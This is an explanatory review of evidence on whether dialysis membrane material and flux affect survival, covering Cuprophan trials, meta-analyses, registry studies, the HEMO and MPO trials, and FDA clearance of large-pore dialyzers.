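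Schiffl, Lang and colleagues (1994), in *Biocompatible membranes in acute renal failure*, compared two groups of 26 patients whose kidneys had failed after surgery. More than 60 percent of the patients on Cuprophan died, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those on polyacrylonitrile. This is the most striking of the early results and the hardest to interpret, because the membranes also differed in flux. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guideline for acute kidney injury 2016* notes that the Cuprophan membrane was low-flux and the polyacrylonitrile one high-flux, so better removal of larger molecules could explain the difference in deaths. The design is also slightly unclear, since the title calls it a "case-controlled study" but the abstract describes a randomized one.

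The early trials soon drew criticism. In a review for the journal *Néphrologie*, Tielemans, Gastaldello and colleagues (1998) argued that methodological biases might invalidate the conclusion that Cuprophan caused more deaths and slower recovery. They still advised doctors to stop using Cuprophan for acute kidney failure until there was better evidence. This advice was consistent with their criticism because nobody had evidence that Cuprophan was the better membrane, so patients risked little by switching even if the trials were wrong.

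### The trials that found no difference

Jörres, Gahl and colleagues closely repeated the first American trial, with more than twice as many patients, in *Haemodialysis-membrane biocompatibility and mortality of patients with dialysis-dependent acute renal failure* (*The Lancet*, 1999). They randomly assigned 180 patients at several centers to Cuprophan or PMMA, both low-flux. This time the main outcome was survival 14 days after the end of treatment, which was 58 percent on Cuprophan and 60 percent on PMMA.

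| Trial | Patients analyzed | Survival, synthetic | Survival, cellulose | Relative risk of death on synthetic (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hakim and colleagues | 72 | 57% | 37% | 0.69 (0.44 to 1.08) |
| Himmelfarb and colleagues | 153 | 57% | 46% | 0.80 (0.57 to 1.10) |
| Jörres and colleagues | 160 | 60% | 58% | 0.96 (0.66 to 1.39) |

The relative risks in the last column are unadjusted and calculated from the published counts or percentages, assuming two groups of equal size for the middle row. All three intervals include 1. Each also includes the other two estimates, so Jörres and colleagues did not refute the earlier trials. Their data are compatible with PMMA cutting deaths by a third, about what the 1994 trial had suggested, and with PMMA raising them by more than a third.

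Survival on the synthetic membranes was almost the same in all three trials, but survival on cellulose rose from 37 to 46 to 58 percent. If Jörres and colleagues had simply enrolled healthier people, their PMMA patients would probably have done better too. Chance may explain the whole difference, because the 1994 figure for Cuprophan comes from 35 people, but the trials also differed in their hospitals and in when they counted deaths.

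In the *Lancet* trial, Jörres and colleagues analyzed only the patients treated according to the protocol, which left out 14 assigned to Cuprophan and 6 assigned to PMMA. Randomization makes two groups comparable at the start, and dropping patients afterward can undo this. If the 14 did unusually badly, the trial understated the harm from Cuprophan.

Schiffl criticized the trial on other grounds, complaining that Jörres and colleagues had given 117 causes for 66 deaths, whereas an independent committee had checked the causes in his own trial. This is a fair criticism of any claim about why the patients died, such as how many died of sepsis, but it doesn't affect the comparison of survival, because the number of deaths is the same however doctors classify them.

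He also suggested why the membrane might matter less in some of these patients. Kidney failure and the illness behind it can activate white blood cells before dialysis begins, which may blur the differences between membranes. A patient with severe sepsis may already have so much inflammation that Cuprophan adds little to it. If that is right, complement activation would be a worse surrogate in sicker patients, even when the same two membranes are compared.

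Gastaldello, Melot and colleagues (2000) compared cellulose diacetate, a modified cellulose, with low-flux and high-flux polysulfone in 159 patients with acute kidney failure. They tested cellulose diacetate rather than Cuprophan because doctors at their hospital normally used it for this condition. Neither survival (P = 0.57) nor time to recovery differed significantly between the three groups. Only the severity of the illness predicted survival. They concluded that modified cellulose was "just as effective" as polysulfone and cheaper.

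That conclusion is too strong, because a trial with only about 50 patients per membrane could miss a large difference. It also has little bearing on Cuprophan, which activates complement much more than cellulose diacetate does. If complement activation does cause deaths, the expected gap between diacetate and polysulfone is smaller than the gap between Cuprophan and polysulfone, and even harder to detect.

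Schiffl emphasized that no study had found Cuprophan superior. If "superior" means better by a statistically significant margin, this argument is weak. Even if the two membranes were equally good, only about one trial in 40 would significantly favor Cuprophan, so a dozen small trials would probably include none that did. If every trial had favored the synthetic membrane, even slightly, chance would be a less likely explanation.

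He also cited totals from an earlier review, in which 121 of 250 patients (48 percent) recovered on Cuprophan and 101 of 161 (63 percent) recovered on more biocompatible membranes. Adding up patients from different studies is risky. The Cuprophan group is much larger, so the two groups draw on the studies in different proportions. If the studies with the sickest patients supplied more of the Cuprophan group, the totals would show a gap even if no single study did.

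### Why the pooled analyses disagreed

A meta-analysis avoids this problem by comparing the two groups within each trial and then averaging the results, giving more weight to the more informative trials. Two meta-analyses of these trials appeared in 2002. *Influence of dialysis membranes on outcomes in acute renal failure* (Subramanian, Venkataraman and Kellum, 2002) pooled survival data from eight trials with 867 patients and found a significant benefit from synthetic membranes. The other, by Bertrand Jaber and colleagues, found no significant benefit.

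Subramanian and colleagues reported an odds ratio for survival of 1.37, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.83. The odds of survival are the number of patients who survive divided by the number who die. If half the patients on cellulose die, their odds are 1, and an odds ratio of 1.37 means that about 58 percent survive on synthetic membranes. The death rate is then 42 percent instead of 50, a relative risk of 0.84 with an interval from about 0.71 to 0.99.

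Jaber later co-wrote the Cochrane review of the subject, which produced a less favorable estimate. Alonso, Lau and Jaber (2008), in *Biocompatible hemodialysis membranes for acute renal failure*, pooled ten studies with 1,100 patients and found a relative risk of death of 0.93, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.07. The ratio for recovery of kidney function was 1.09 (0.90 to 1.31), where a figure above 1 favors the synthetic membranes. High flux made no clear difference to deaths either.

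Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of studies. According to an earlier summary of the work, *Does biocompatibility of dialysis membranes affect survival in patients with acute renal failure?* (Venkataraman, Subramanian and Kellum, 2001), Subramanian's group accepted any prospective study that reported deaths by membrane, randomized or not. The Cochrane review required random or nearly random assignment, such as alternation, and could also include trials published later.

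The statistical models differed too. Subramanian and colleagues used a fixed-effects model, in which the true effect is the same in every trial. Alonso and colleagues used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary, as it might if the membrane matters less in sicker patients. A random-effects model usually gives a wider interval when results differ between trials. The lower end of Subramanian's interval was 1.02, so a slightly wider interval would have included 1 and the result would not have been statistically significant.

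The choice that bears most on complement is how to classify modified cellulose. Alonso and colleagues put every cellulose membrane in the bioincompatible group, including modified ones that activate complement only moderately. If the harm comes mainly from Cuprophan, this grouping dilutes the measured effect. Subramanian and colleagues split the trials by type of cellulose and found an odds ratio for survival of 1.64 (1.10 to 2.45) against unsubstituted cellulose but only 1.20 (0.73 to 1.97) against modified cellulose. According to Schiffl, Jaber's own group had reported in a 1999 meeting abstract that unsubstituted cellulose lowered survival.

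We would expect this pattern if complement activation were a good surrogate, because the most deaths occurred on the membrane that activates complement most. But chance could easily produce the difference between the two odds ratios, 1.64 and 1.20 (P is about 0.3 when they are compared directly). The effects may not differ just because one is significant and the other isn't. *Renal replacement therapy in adult and pediatric intensive care*, from a French expert panel, described the excess deaths with Cuprophan as "at the limit of significance", which seems about right.

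The two pooled results are also closer than their conclusions suggest. Subramanian's interval for the relative risk, converted as above, runs from 0.71 to 0.99, and the Cochrane interval runs from 0.81 to 1.07. A true reduction in deaths of about 10 percent would fit both.

### How large a benefit the trials could have missed

If half of all patients on cellulose membranes die, a relative risk of 0.93 means that 46.5 percent of those on synthetic membranes die, or 35 fewer per 1,000. The Cochrane interval runs from a 19 percent cut in deaths (95 fewer per 1,000) to a 7 percent rise (35 more). The middle of the interval fits the data better than either end.

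How many patients would a trial need to detect a fall from 50 to 46.5 percent? Researchers usually plan for 80 percent power, which means that if the benefit is real, the trial has an 80 percent chance of finding it statistically significant. With p₁ and p₂ for the two death rates, the standard approximation is

patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 0.05 threshold for significance and the 0.84 to 80 percent power. The bracket measures how much the number of deaths varies by chance, and comes to 0.25 + 0.249 = 0.499. The difference between the rates is 0.035, which squared is 0.001225. The trial therefore needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.499 ÷ 0.001225, or roughly 3,200 patients in each group and 6,400 in all. Because the difference is squared, halving the expected benefit roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

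None of the trials was nearly large enough to reliably detect a fall in the death rate from 50 percent to 46.5 percent. A trial with 36 patients per group, about the size of the 1994 trial, would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit only if the membrane cut the death rate from 50 percent to about 20 percent. Even a single trial with all 1,100 patients in the Cochrane review would have only about a 21 percent chance of detecting a fall to 46.5 percent, though it could reliably detect a fall to about 42 percent.

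A benefit of 3.5 percentage points would still be well worth having, because switching dialyzers would save one life for every 29 patients treated. Schiffl pointed out that membranes add little to the cost of a long stay in intensive care, and he compared the scientific arguments against newer membranes to those of the tobacco industry. The comparison is unfair to people who were asking for better trials, but he was right that a cheap change with little known risk needs less proof than an expensive one.

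Alonso and colleagues' conclusion that synthetic membranes had "no demonstrable clinical advantage" does not mean that the membranes are equally safe. Showing that would have required a much narrower interval around 1. For someone who starts with no opinion either way, the pooled data make it about 85 percent likely that synthetic membranes reduce deaths at least slightly, though this figure assumes the trials' methods were sound.

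The review is evidence against an effect as large as the early trials suggested. The 1994 trial's relative risk of 0.69 is well outside the Cochrane interval, though that interval is for an average over all kinds of cellulose. In patients with acute kidney failure, a large reduction in complement activation was accompanied by a change in deaths of probably no more than a fifth, and possibly none. The trials followed patients through weeks of dialysis at most, so they could not test whether repeated activation damages the arteries over years.

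Nobody ran the trial of 6,400 patients. By the time of Schiffl's letter, two surveys had found that only 8 percent of patients on dialysis for acute kidney failure were still using Cuprophan.

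## Long-term dialysis: lower deaths in registries, no clear gain in trials

If repeated complement activation shortens lives, the effect should be largest in people who stay on dialysis for years. The early evidence for such an effect came from American records and looked strong.

### The American registry studies

*Effect of the dialysis membrane on mortality of chronic hemodialysis patients* (Hakim, Held and colleagues, 1996) used data from the United States Renal Data System, a national registry of people with kidney failure. Hakim had also led the 1994 trial in acute kidney failure, and had proposed that membranes that activate complement shorten patients' lives. The 1996 study compared patients on unsubstituted cellulose, modified cellulose and synthetic membranes, and adjusted for many other illnesses. It included only patients whose clinics had recorded how much urea a session removed,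 to account for differences in the amount of dialysis. The risk of death was about 25 percent lower on modified cellulose and synthetic membranes than on unsubstituted cellulose.

That would be a very large benefit. Locatelli, Martin-Malo and colleagues (2009), in *Effect of Membrane Permeability on Survival of Hemodialysis Patients*, put mortality on dialysis in the United States at 24 percent a year. At that rate, a relative risk of 0.75 would mean 18 deaths per 100 patients each year instead of 24.

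Bloembergen, Hakim and colleagues then separated the deaths by cause in *Relationship of dialysis membrane and cause-specific mortality* (1999). They used 4,055 patients from the registry who had been on dialysis for at least a year, and adjusted for 21 other factors. Compared with patients on unsubstituted cellulose, those on the other membranes had a 31 percent lower risk of dying from infection (P = 0.03) and a 26 percent lower risk of dying from coronary artery disease (P = 0.07). Deaths from cancer did not differ clearly. This roughly matches what the complement theory predicts. Stroke fits less well, because it is also largely a disease of the arteries but its relative risk was 1.08. And good nursing can do a lot to prevent deaths from infection, whatever the membrane.

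John Daugirdas, a kidney specialist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, reviewed the 1996 study for HDCN (1996), a website for kidney doctors, and doubted that it had shown the membrane to be the cause of the lower death rate. Another analysis of the registry found that clinics using synthetic membranes also spent more per patient on staff. High-flux membranes also need a machine that precisely controls how much water leaves the patient, and better fluid control may itself improve survival. Either difference could be a confounder, meaning that it, rather than the membrane, could explain the lower death rate. Hakim's team had adjusted for illness and region, but those adjustments don't account for differences in staffing.

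Daugirdas's point about reuse counts most directly against complement as the explanation. Most patients in the study reused their dialyzers after the clinic cleaned them. Heierli and colleagues found that a Cuprophan dialyzer is much milder the second time, probably because blood proteins have coated the fibers. Bleach strips this coating off. If complement was killing patients, those whose clinics cleaned with bleach should have died more often, but the data showed no such trend. (The clinics used many cleaning methods, with few patients on each, so the study could have missed a real trend.) Patients whose clinics reused Cuprophan without bleach spent most of their sessions on a fairly mild surface, so it is hard to see how complement could account for a 25 percent gap in mortality.

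In 1996 he thought the case against unsubstituted cellulose was weak, and "certainly not" strong on mortality. But he accepted that the registry result still needed an explanation, and that the membrane was one possibility.

A much larger registry study from Japan shows how much adjustment can change such results. *Effect of dialyzer membrane materials on survival in chronic hemodialysis patients* followed 142,412 people for a year, nearly all of them on modern high-flux membranes, and 10,163 died. Before adjustment, patients on PMMA had a 36 percent higher death rate than patients on polysulfone, but they were also older and had more heart and vascular disease. Adjusting for such basic factors reduced the excess, and also adjusting for the amount of dialysis and the flux left no clear difference. After further adjustment for nutrition and inflammation, patients on PMMA had a significantly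 lower death rate than those on polysulfone.

So the same membrane looked worse, equal or better depending on what the researchers adjusted for. The last adjustment, for inflammation, is debatable. If a membrane causes inflammation, and inflammation causes deaths, adjusting for it removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. Leaving it out can also bias the comparison, because doctors may choose particular membranes for patients who are already inflamed.

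### Middle molecules as a rival explanation

Daugirdas had noticed that within some membrane groups in Hakim's study, patients whose dialyzers let more water through died less often. Hakim argued that more permeable membranes also tend to activate less complement. Daugirdas agreed, but a trend within a single type of membrane suggested that the pores might matter more than the surface.

Leypoldt, Cheung and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of dialysis membranes and middle molecule removal*, examined this possibility with the same registry. They studied patients who had been on dialysis for at least a year and used one of the 19 most common dialyzers. They used vitamin B12, which is more than 20 times as heavy as urea, as a marker for middle molecules, and estimated the total volume that each patient's treatment cleared of B12 from laboratory figures for the dialyzer. After adjustment for illness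 and urea removal, each 10 percent increase in this volume was associated with a 4.7 percent lower risk of death. They concluded that mortality may differ between membranes because some remove more middle molecules than others.

Six such steps multiply to a relative risk of 0.75 (0.953 to the sixth power), so a treatment that cleared 60 to 80 percent more B12 could account for the whole gap in Hakim's study, even if complement had no effect. But Leypoldt and colleagues did not measure B12 removal in patients. Their estimates depended on the laboratory figure for each model of dialyzer, so they were still largely comparing dialyzers, and the clinics that bought the more permeable ones may have been better staffed. Their analysis therefore has much the same confounding as Hakim's.

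### Trials that changed only the material

A randomized comparison of Cuprophan with a low-flux synthetic membrane addresses confounding by both clinic and pore size. *Effects of different membranes and dialysis technologies on patient treatment tolerance* (Locatelli, Ronco and colleagues, 1996) reports such a trial in Italy, which assigned 132 patients to Cuprophan and 147 to low-flux polysulfone, with a planned follow-up of two years. (Another 101 patients had high-flux polysulfone, half of them with hemodiafiltration, which also washes waste out with large volumes of fluid.) The trial showed no difference between Cuprophan and low-flux polysulfone in its combined end points, which covered treatment tolerance and nutrition.

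Nutrition was of interest because inflammation might kill partly by causing malnutrition. A smaller American trial by Parker and colleagues had just reported that patients on low-flux PMMA maintained their weight and blood albumin better than patients on cellulose. The Italian trial found no such advantage. Daugirdas (1996) noted that, if anything, body weight and blood pressure during sessions were slightly better on Cuprophan, and suggested that uneven dropout might have produced the American result. In the American trial, 56 of the 79 patients on PMMA left early, compared with 37 of the 80 on cellulose. By far the most common reason on PMMA was inadequate dialysis, which accounted for 25 departures there and 4 on cellulose. If the patients who left were less well nourished, those who stayed would have looked healthy whichever membrane they used.

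Neither trial provided much evidence about survival. MacLeod, Grant and colleagues reviewed the trials in *Effectiveness and efficiency of methods of dialysis therapy for end-stage renal disease* (1998), an early version of the review they later published through Cochrane. They list 20 deaths among the 279 Italian patients, 164 of whom did not complete the two years, 89 of them for "technical reasons". In the American trial 16 patients died, 8 in each group. Two tiny trials added 6 deaths, for a total of 42 among 484 patients. Many of the other trials in the 1998 review were crossover studies, in which each patient used several membranes in turn, each for a session or a few weeks. Such trials can show how membranes affect blood tests, but they are almost useless for comparing deaths.

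How many deaths would a trial have needed? For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is

deaths needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln RR)²

where ln RR is the natural logarithm of the relative risk that the researchers hope to detect, and the other numbers again stand for the 0.05 threshold and 80 percent power. For Hakim's relative risk of 0.75, ln RR is −0.288, which squared is 0.083, and the answer is about 380 deaths. With 42 deaths, even a perfectly run trial could reliably detect only a relative risk of about 0.42. The new membrane would have had to prevent well over half of all deaths.

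The 2005 Cochrane review correctly found no evidence of lower mortality on synthetic membranes, but its trials could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one in the American registry. An intermediate version of the review, *Comparison of cellulose, modified cellulose and synthetic membranes in the haemodialysis*, makes this uncertainty clearer. It describes the confidence intervals as generally wide and adds that what evidence there was favored synthetic membranes, mostly on blood tests.

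A large enough trial was feasible. At the American death rate of 24 percent a year, about 1,000 patients followed for two years would have produced the 380 deaths needed. The Italian trial had very few deaths to compare because its patients were unusually healthy. It excluded people with severe heart failure, a recent heart attack or a recent stroke, and only about one in twenty of its patients had diabetes.

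Symptoms during dialysis are easier to study because they are common, but here too the evidence weakened as the analysis improved. The 1998 review found that nausea and vomiting were less frequent on synthetic membranes than on cellulose, with an odds ratio of 0.62 (0.49 to 0.78). The review counted sessions rather than patients, and nearly all the sessions came from two trials with fewer than 80 patients in total. A patient who is often sick contributes many sick sessions, so treating each session as independent made the interval much too narrow. The intermediate version of the review corrected for this and no longer found a clear difference in symptoms.

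In one of these trials, the result also depended on who reported it. Patients reported blood pressure problems in 32 percent of sessions on cellulose membranes and 22 percent on synthetic ones, which favored synthetic membranes. Staff recorded low blood pressure in 10 and 12 percent, which slightly favored cellulose. MacLeod, Grant and colleagues found no mention of blinding, so patients and staff may have known which membrane was in use.

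### A benefit other than survival: amyloid disease

Beta-2 microglobulin forms deposits called amyloid, which damage bones and joints. They also squeeze the nerve at the wrist, causing the pain and numbness of carpal tunnel syndrome. The disease is rare in the first five years of dialysis, but MacLeod and colleagues report that it affects half of patients by twelve years.

In one six-year trial, amyloid disease was far less common on high-flux polysulfone than on low-flux cellulose. The Cochrane review gives a relative risk of 0.03 (interval 0.00 to 0.54), based on 14 cases out of 20 on cellulose and none out of 20 on polysulfone. But the 1998 review describes a trial of 24 patients, of whom 20 remained, 10 in each group. The 20 counted in each group were probably wrists rather than patients, which would make the published interval too narrow because a patient's two wrists are not independent.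 Even so, 14 affected wrists would mean that at least 7 of the 10 patients on cellulose had the disease, compared with none of the 10 on polysulfone, and chance would rarely produce such a difference.

*High-flux hemodialysis postpones clinical manifestation of dialysis-related amyloidosis* (Küchle et al., 1996) describes a controlled study of similar size with results in the same direction. It resembles the six-year trial closely enough that the two may share patients, so it is safer not to count it as independent confirmation.

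Beta-2 microglobulin is a more credible surrogate for amyloid disease than complement is for death, because the amyloid deposits are made of this protein and few inferred steps separate the marker from the injury. The benefit seems to come from the membrane's pore size. In the Italian trial, beta-2 microglobulin averaged 37.5 milligrams per liter on both Cuprophan and low-flux polysulfone, while high-flux polysulfone lowered it by 23 percent. A synthetic membrane with small pores would probably have done little for the amyloid disease in these patients' wrists.

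Larger trials have not settled how much pain and disability high-flux dialysis prevents. The 2012 Cochrane review of membrane flux found that high-flux membranes lowered beta-2 microglobulin by about 12 milligrams per liter, but the trials had too little information on carpal tunnel syndrome or joint disease to estimate an effect. Most of the trials ended before many patients could have developed either condition.

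### HEMO and MPO: large trials of flux

HEMO, a trial supported by the US National Institutes of Health, was the first in long-term dialysis with enough deaths to detect a moderate benefit. It enrolled 1,846 patients, and its main results appeared in 2002. The investigators assigned each patient to one of four combinations of flux (high or low) and dialysis dose (high or standard). In this factorial design, every patient contributes to both comparisons. Clearance of beta-2 microglobulin averaged 34 milliliters per minute with high flux and 3 with low flux, so the two flux groups did receive different treatment.

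The HEMO investigators left out unsubstituted cellulose because, as Daugirdas explained in HDCN, they wanted to separate the effects of flux from those of biocompatibility. The planned low-flux dialyzers were cellulose acetate and low-flux polysulfone, and the high-flux ones were cellulose triacetate and high-flux polysulfone. HEMO, the largest trial of dialysis membranes, was therefore a good test of pore size, but it provides no evidence on whether Cuprophan, an unsubstituted cellulose membrane, increased deaths.

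Locatelli and colleagues published the Membrane Permeability Outcome (MPO) trial in 2009. It enrolled patients at 59 European centers who had been on dialysis for no more than two months. HEMO's patients had been on dialysis for an average of 3.7 years, and 60 percent had already been using high-flux membranes. Patients who have survived that long may be unusually robust, and earlier high-flux treatment could have reduced the difference between HEMO's high-flux and low-flux groups.

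| Comparison | Patients | Relative risk of death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| HEMO: high or low flux | 1,846 | 0.92 (0.81 to 1.05) |
| HEMO: high or low flux, more than 3.7 years on dialysis | 577 | 0.68 (0.53 to 0.86) |
| MPO: high or low flux | 647 | 0.76 (0.56 to 1.04) |
| MPO: albumin of 4 g/dl or less | 493 | 0.63 (0.45 to 0.90) |
| MPO: albumin above 4 g/dl | 154 | 1.82 (0.86 to 3.82) |
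| HEMO: high or standard dose | 1,846 | 0.96 (0.84 to 1.10) |

The MPO figures are hazard ratios, which compare death rates over time and can be read much like relative risks. A value below 1 favors high flux or, in the last row, the high dose.

Neither trial found a statistically significant benefit from high-flux membranes across all its patients. HEMO's confidence interval runs from a 19 percent reduction in deaths to a 5 percent increase. The interval's width implies roughly 900 deaths, enough to reliably detect a reduction of about 17 percent but not one of 8 percent. MPO had only 162 deaths, so it could reliably detect only reductions of about 36 percent or more.

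The result in MPO's low-albumin patients deserves more credit than most subgroup findings because the low-albumin comparison was the trial's original hypothesis, not one chosen after seeing the data. The investigators had planned to enroll only patients with low albumin, which is a sign of poor nutrition or inflammation and predicts early death. After 11 months they had found just 114, so they extended recruitment and also admitted patients with normal albumin as a separate group.

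There are still reasons for caution. Locatelli and colleagues left 91 of the 738 enrolled patients out of the analysis, 54 of them because they had not reached the minimum dialysis dose. In patients with normal albumin, the estimate pointed toward harm from high flux, and it is hard to see why removing more waste would hurt the healthier patients. In HEMO, which had many more deaths, there was no sign that the effect of flux depended on albumin. Fresenius, which sells high-flux dialyzers, supported Locatelli's trial and paid for its statistical analysis.

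MPO also did not test biocompatibility. Almost all the high-flux dialyzers and 75 percent of the low-flux ones were synthetic, and most of the other low-flux dialyzers were modified cellulose. At most a few percent of the low-flux group could have used the membrane that Hakim had implicated.

In HEMO, the subgroup of people who had been on dialysis for more than 3.7 years had a 32 percent lower risk. The UK's Renal Association mentions this result in its guideline on hemodialysis, along with a 20 percent reduction in cardiac deaths among all the patients. The subgroup result could mean that middle molecules do their damage slowly, but in MPO the benefit appeared in people who had only just started dialysis.

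### More urea removed, no clear gain in survival

HEMO also tested the dose of dialysis, another marker that doctors had reason to trust. Dose is measured by Kt/V, where K is the rate at which the dialyzer clears urea, t is the length of the session and V is the volume of water in the patient's body. The high-dose group had an average Kt/V of 1.71 and 75 percent of urea removed per session, compared with 1.32 and 66 percent in the standard group. The relative risk of death in the high-dose group was 0.96, with a confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.10.

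Observational data suggest that dialysis dose strongly affects mortality. In the Japanese registry, compared with patients with a Kt/V between 1.2 and 1.4, those below 0.8 had more than twice the death rate, and those at 2.0 or above had a rate 21 percent lower. But HEMO tested an increase that covers only a small part of this range. In Japan, patients in the 1.6–1.8 band had a death rate only 9 percent lower than those in the 1.2–1.4 band, a difference well within HEMO's confidence interval. The trial makes a large gain from the higher dose unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

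A marker can therefore predict outcomes well over one part of its range and poorly over another. People without kidneys die if dialysis removes too little waste, but once a patient is getting an adequate dose, removing more urea may do little to prevent deaths from other causes. The same could be true of complement activation. Switching from Cuprophan to a modified cellulose might save lives even if a further switch to the mildest polysulfone does not.

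### Fewer cardiovascular deaths with high flux

The 2012 Cochrane review combined HEMO, MPO and smaller trials. High-flux membranes reduced deaths from heart and circulatory disease, with a relative risk of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99), and the reviewers described the likely benefit as about 15 percent. That amounts to roughly three fewer cardiovascular deaths for every 100 people treated for two years. The relative risk of death from all causes was 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04), and according to the review's summary, high flux "did not reduce overall risk of death".

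The two results are compatible. In MPO, 46 percent of deaths were cardiovascular. If high flux prevents 17 percent of those and has no effect on other deaths, total deaths fall by about 8 percent. The resulting relative risk of 0.92 is well inside Cochrane's interval and happens to equal HEMO's estimate. The cardiovascular result is uncertain, since its interval almost reaches 1 and deciding whether a dialysis patient died of heart disease often takes some judgment. The reviewers also suspected selective reporting in a few trials and asked for a large new one. Huang, Bai and colleagues still call the effect of membrane type on survival controversial in their 2024 paper on elderly patients, *Effects of low-flux and high-flux hemodialysis on the survival*.

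Flux is useful for judging the older registry studies of membrane material, because researchers have studied it both with and without randomization. Locatelli and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 14,000 American patients in which mortality was 24 percent higher on low-flux synthetic membranes than on high-flux ones, equivalent to a reduction of about 19 percent with high flux. They also cite a European study in which high flux was associated with 38 percent fewer deaths. Cochrane's estimate from randomized trials is a reduction of 5 percent. The gap may be partly because many patients in the HEMO trial had already used high-flux membranes, but confounding seems the more likely explanation, since clinics that buy better dialyzers probably also provide better care in other ways.

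Hakim's estimate of 25 percent came from the same registry system and could have the same bias. If replacing Cuprophan lowered the death rate by 8 percent, a trial would need about 4,500 deaths to detect the difference reliably, more than a hundred times as many as the trials of membrane material had recorded by 1998.

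## What regulators and clinicians accepted as evidence

Clinics replaced Cuprophan without a trial showing that patients would live longer, and US law did not require one. A company may sell a dialyzer in the United States once the FDA agrees it is equivalent to one already on the market. Doctors can then choose it for whatever reasons they find convincing.

### Clearance and approval

Congress gave the FDA broad powers over medical devices on May 28, 1976. The law sorts devices into three classes by risk. A company normally needs premarket approval for a device in class III, the riskiest, and must give reasonable assurance, usually through clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

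Most dialyzers reach the market through an easier route, 510(k) clearance. The company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device that was on sale before that date in 1976 or that the FDA has cleared since. Cuprophan dialyzers were in use before 1976, so one could in principle serve as the predicate for a new cellulose dialyzer that activated complement just as strongly.

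A cleared dialyzer is not "FDA-approved", and companies may not call it that. FDA's *Content of Premarket Notifications for Conventional and High Permeability Hemodialyzers* (1998), a guidance document for manufacturers, states that labels and advertisements may not imply approval "in any manner".

In 1998 the FDA still listed high-flux dialyzers in class III, but they were cleared through the 510(k) process. The law allowed this for older types of class III device until the FDA called for premarket approval applications. The FDA later moved high-flux dialyzers to class II.

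### What the FDA asks for

The 1998 guidance starts with toxicity. It advises companies to soak the membrane and the rest of the dialyzer separately and test what comes out of each. If they were soaked together, the fibers' large surface could dilute a toxic substance from a small part such as an end cap. The tests check whether the extracts kill cells, irritate tissue, cause allergies, damage DNA or burst red blood cells. A company that uses a well-known material with a long safety record can skip some or all of the tests if it justifies doing so.

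The company then runs bench tests on at least three dialyzers of each model. It measures how fast water passes through the membrane under pressure. It also measures how fast the dialyzer clears urea, creatinine and a larger molecule, either vitamin B12 or inulin, at several blood flow rates.

Even a dialyzer made from a familiar material needs data from 12 patients, mainly to confirm that it removes water from people as it did in laboratory tests. For a new material or a significantly different design, the guidance recommends at least 12 patients and 36 treatments. The company then reports how much urea, albumin and beta-2 microglobulin the dialyzer removed, any adverse events, and data on complement activation and clotting. The guidance sets no upper limit for complement activation.

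It also does not call for survival data, which a study of this size could not provide. If each of the 12 patients had 36 treatments, the study would last 12 weeks and, at the death rate of 24 percent a year among American dialysis patients, would record fewer than one death on average.

A study of 12 patients also provides little evidence about acute reactions. If a new membrane causes acute reactions in 22 percent of patients, the chance that none of the 12 reacts is 0.78 to the twelfth power, or about 5 percent, so a study with no reactions can't confidently rule out a danger even that common. The reactions to AN69 mostly affected people taking ACE inhibitors, and a group of 12 might not include anyone who takes one.

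The FDA treats complement activation as a possible hazard that companies should measure, and does not accept a low value as evidence that patients live longer. A company needs supporting data to claim a clinical benefit on the label.

### Theranova and Elisio-HX

Theranova is a dialyzer from Baxter, the company that had made the Althane dialyzers. Its pores are larger than in an ordinary high-flux membrane, so it removes heavier molecules. Because of this difference, Baxter used the FDA's De Novo route, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA granted the request in August 2020, creating a new category with its own testing requirements. Later products can use Theranova as their predicate.

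Baxter's main evidence was a randomized trial of 172 patients at 21 American centers, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Half used Theranova for 24 weeks and half used Elisio-17H, a high-flux dialyzer from the Japanese company Nipro. The FDA's summary of the evidence appears in Innolitics' *Theranova Dialyzers, Theranova 400 Dialyzer, Theranova 500 Dialyzer*, an entry in a database of FDA decisions. The main measure of efficacy was removal of lambda free light chains, antibody fragments about 750 times as heavy as urea. A session on Theranova lowered their level by 32 percent, compared with 18 percent on Elisio-17H. The confidence interval for the difference was 10.5 to 19.2 percentage points.

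The main safety measure was albumin, because larger pores might let it through. After 24 weeks, albumin levels in the two groups differed by 0.015 grams per deciliter. Based on the confidence interval, albumin could have been up to 0.098 lower with Theranova, which was within the limit of 0.177 that the investigators had set in advance.

The trial therefore showed convincingly that Theranova removes more light chains without a lasting loss of albumin. It is much less clear that this helps patients. The FDA called the role of lambda light chains in the illness caused by kidney failure "debatable", and explained that they were a readily available marker of about the right size. They stood in for other large molecules, some of which may be toxic. To conclude that Theranova improves health, one has to assume both that it removes the toxic molecules too and that removing more of them makes patients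 healthier.

Some of the other results give reason for doubt. Each session with Theranova removed more complement factor D, a protein the alternative pathway needs, but the change in patients' factor D levels over the 24 weeks did not differ between the groups. Neither did C-reactive protein, a common measure of inflammation, or quality of life. Three patients died in each group, for a relative risk of 1 with a confidence interval from about 0.2 to 4.8.

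The FDA acknowledged that the trial lasted six months, whereas patients might use the dialyzer for life. In its defense, the agency noted that doctors have never known exactly which molecules cause the illness, and that even urea's role is questionable. This is true, but people with no kidney function die without dialysis, so we know that removing waste in general helps them, whether or not urea is toxic. Nobody has comparable evidence that removing more light chains helps.

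According to its official indication, Theranova removes more of various middle molecules that "may play a pathologic role in the uremic clinical syndrome", the medical name for the illness. The indication does not include a claim that this improves patients' health.

Nipro copied this wording exactly for its own large-pore dialyzer, which the FDA cleared on July 28, 2026, three months after receiving the application. Innolitics' *ELISIO™-HX* contains the documents. Nipro named Theranova as a predicate, so it did not have to run a trial like Baxter's. It studied 18 patients at one site, with no control group. Each had one session on their usual Elisio-H dialyzer and then used Elisio-HX for 12 weeks, and 13 completed all 36 treatment visits.

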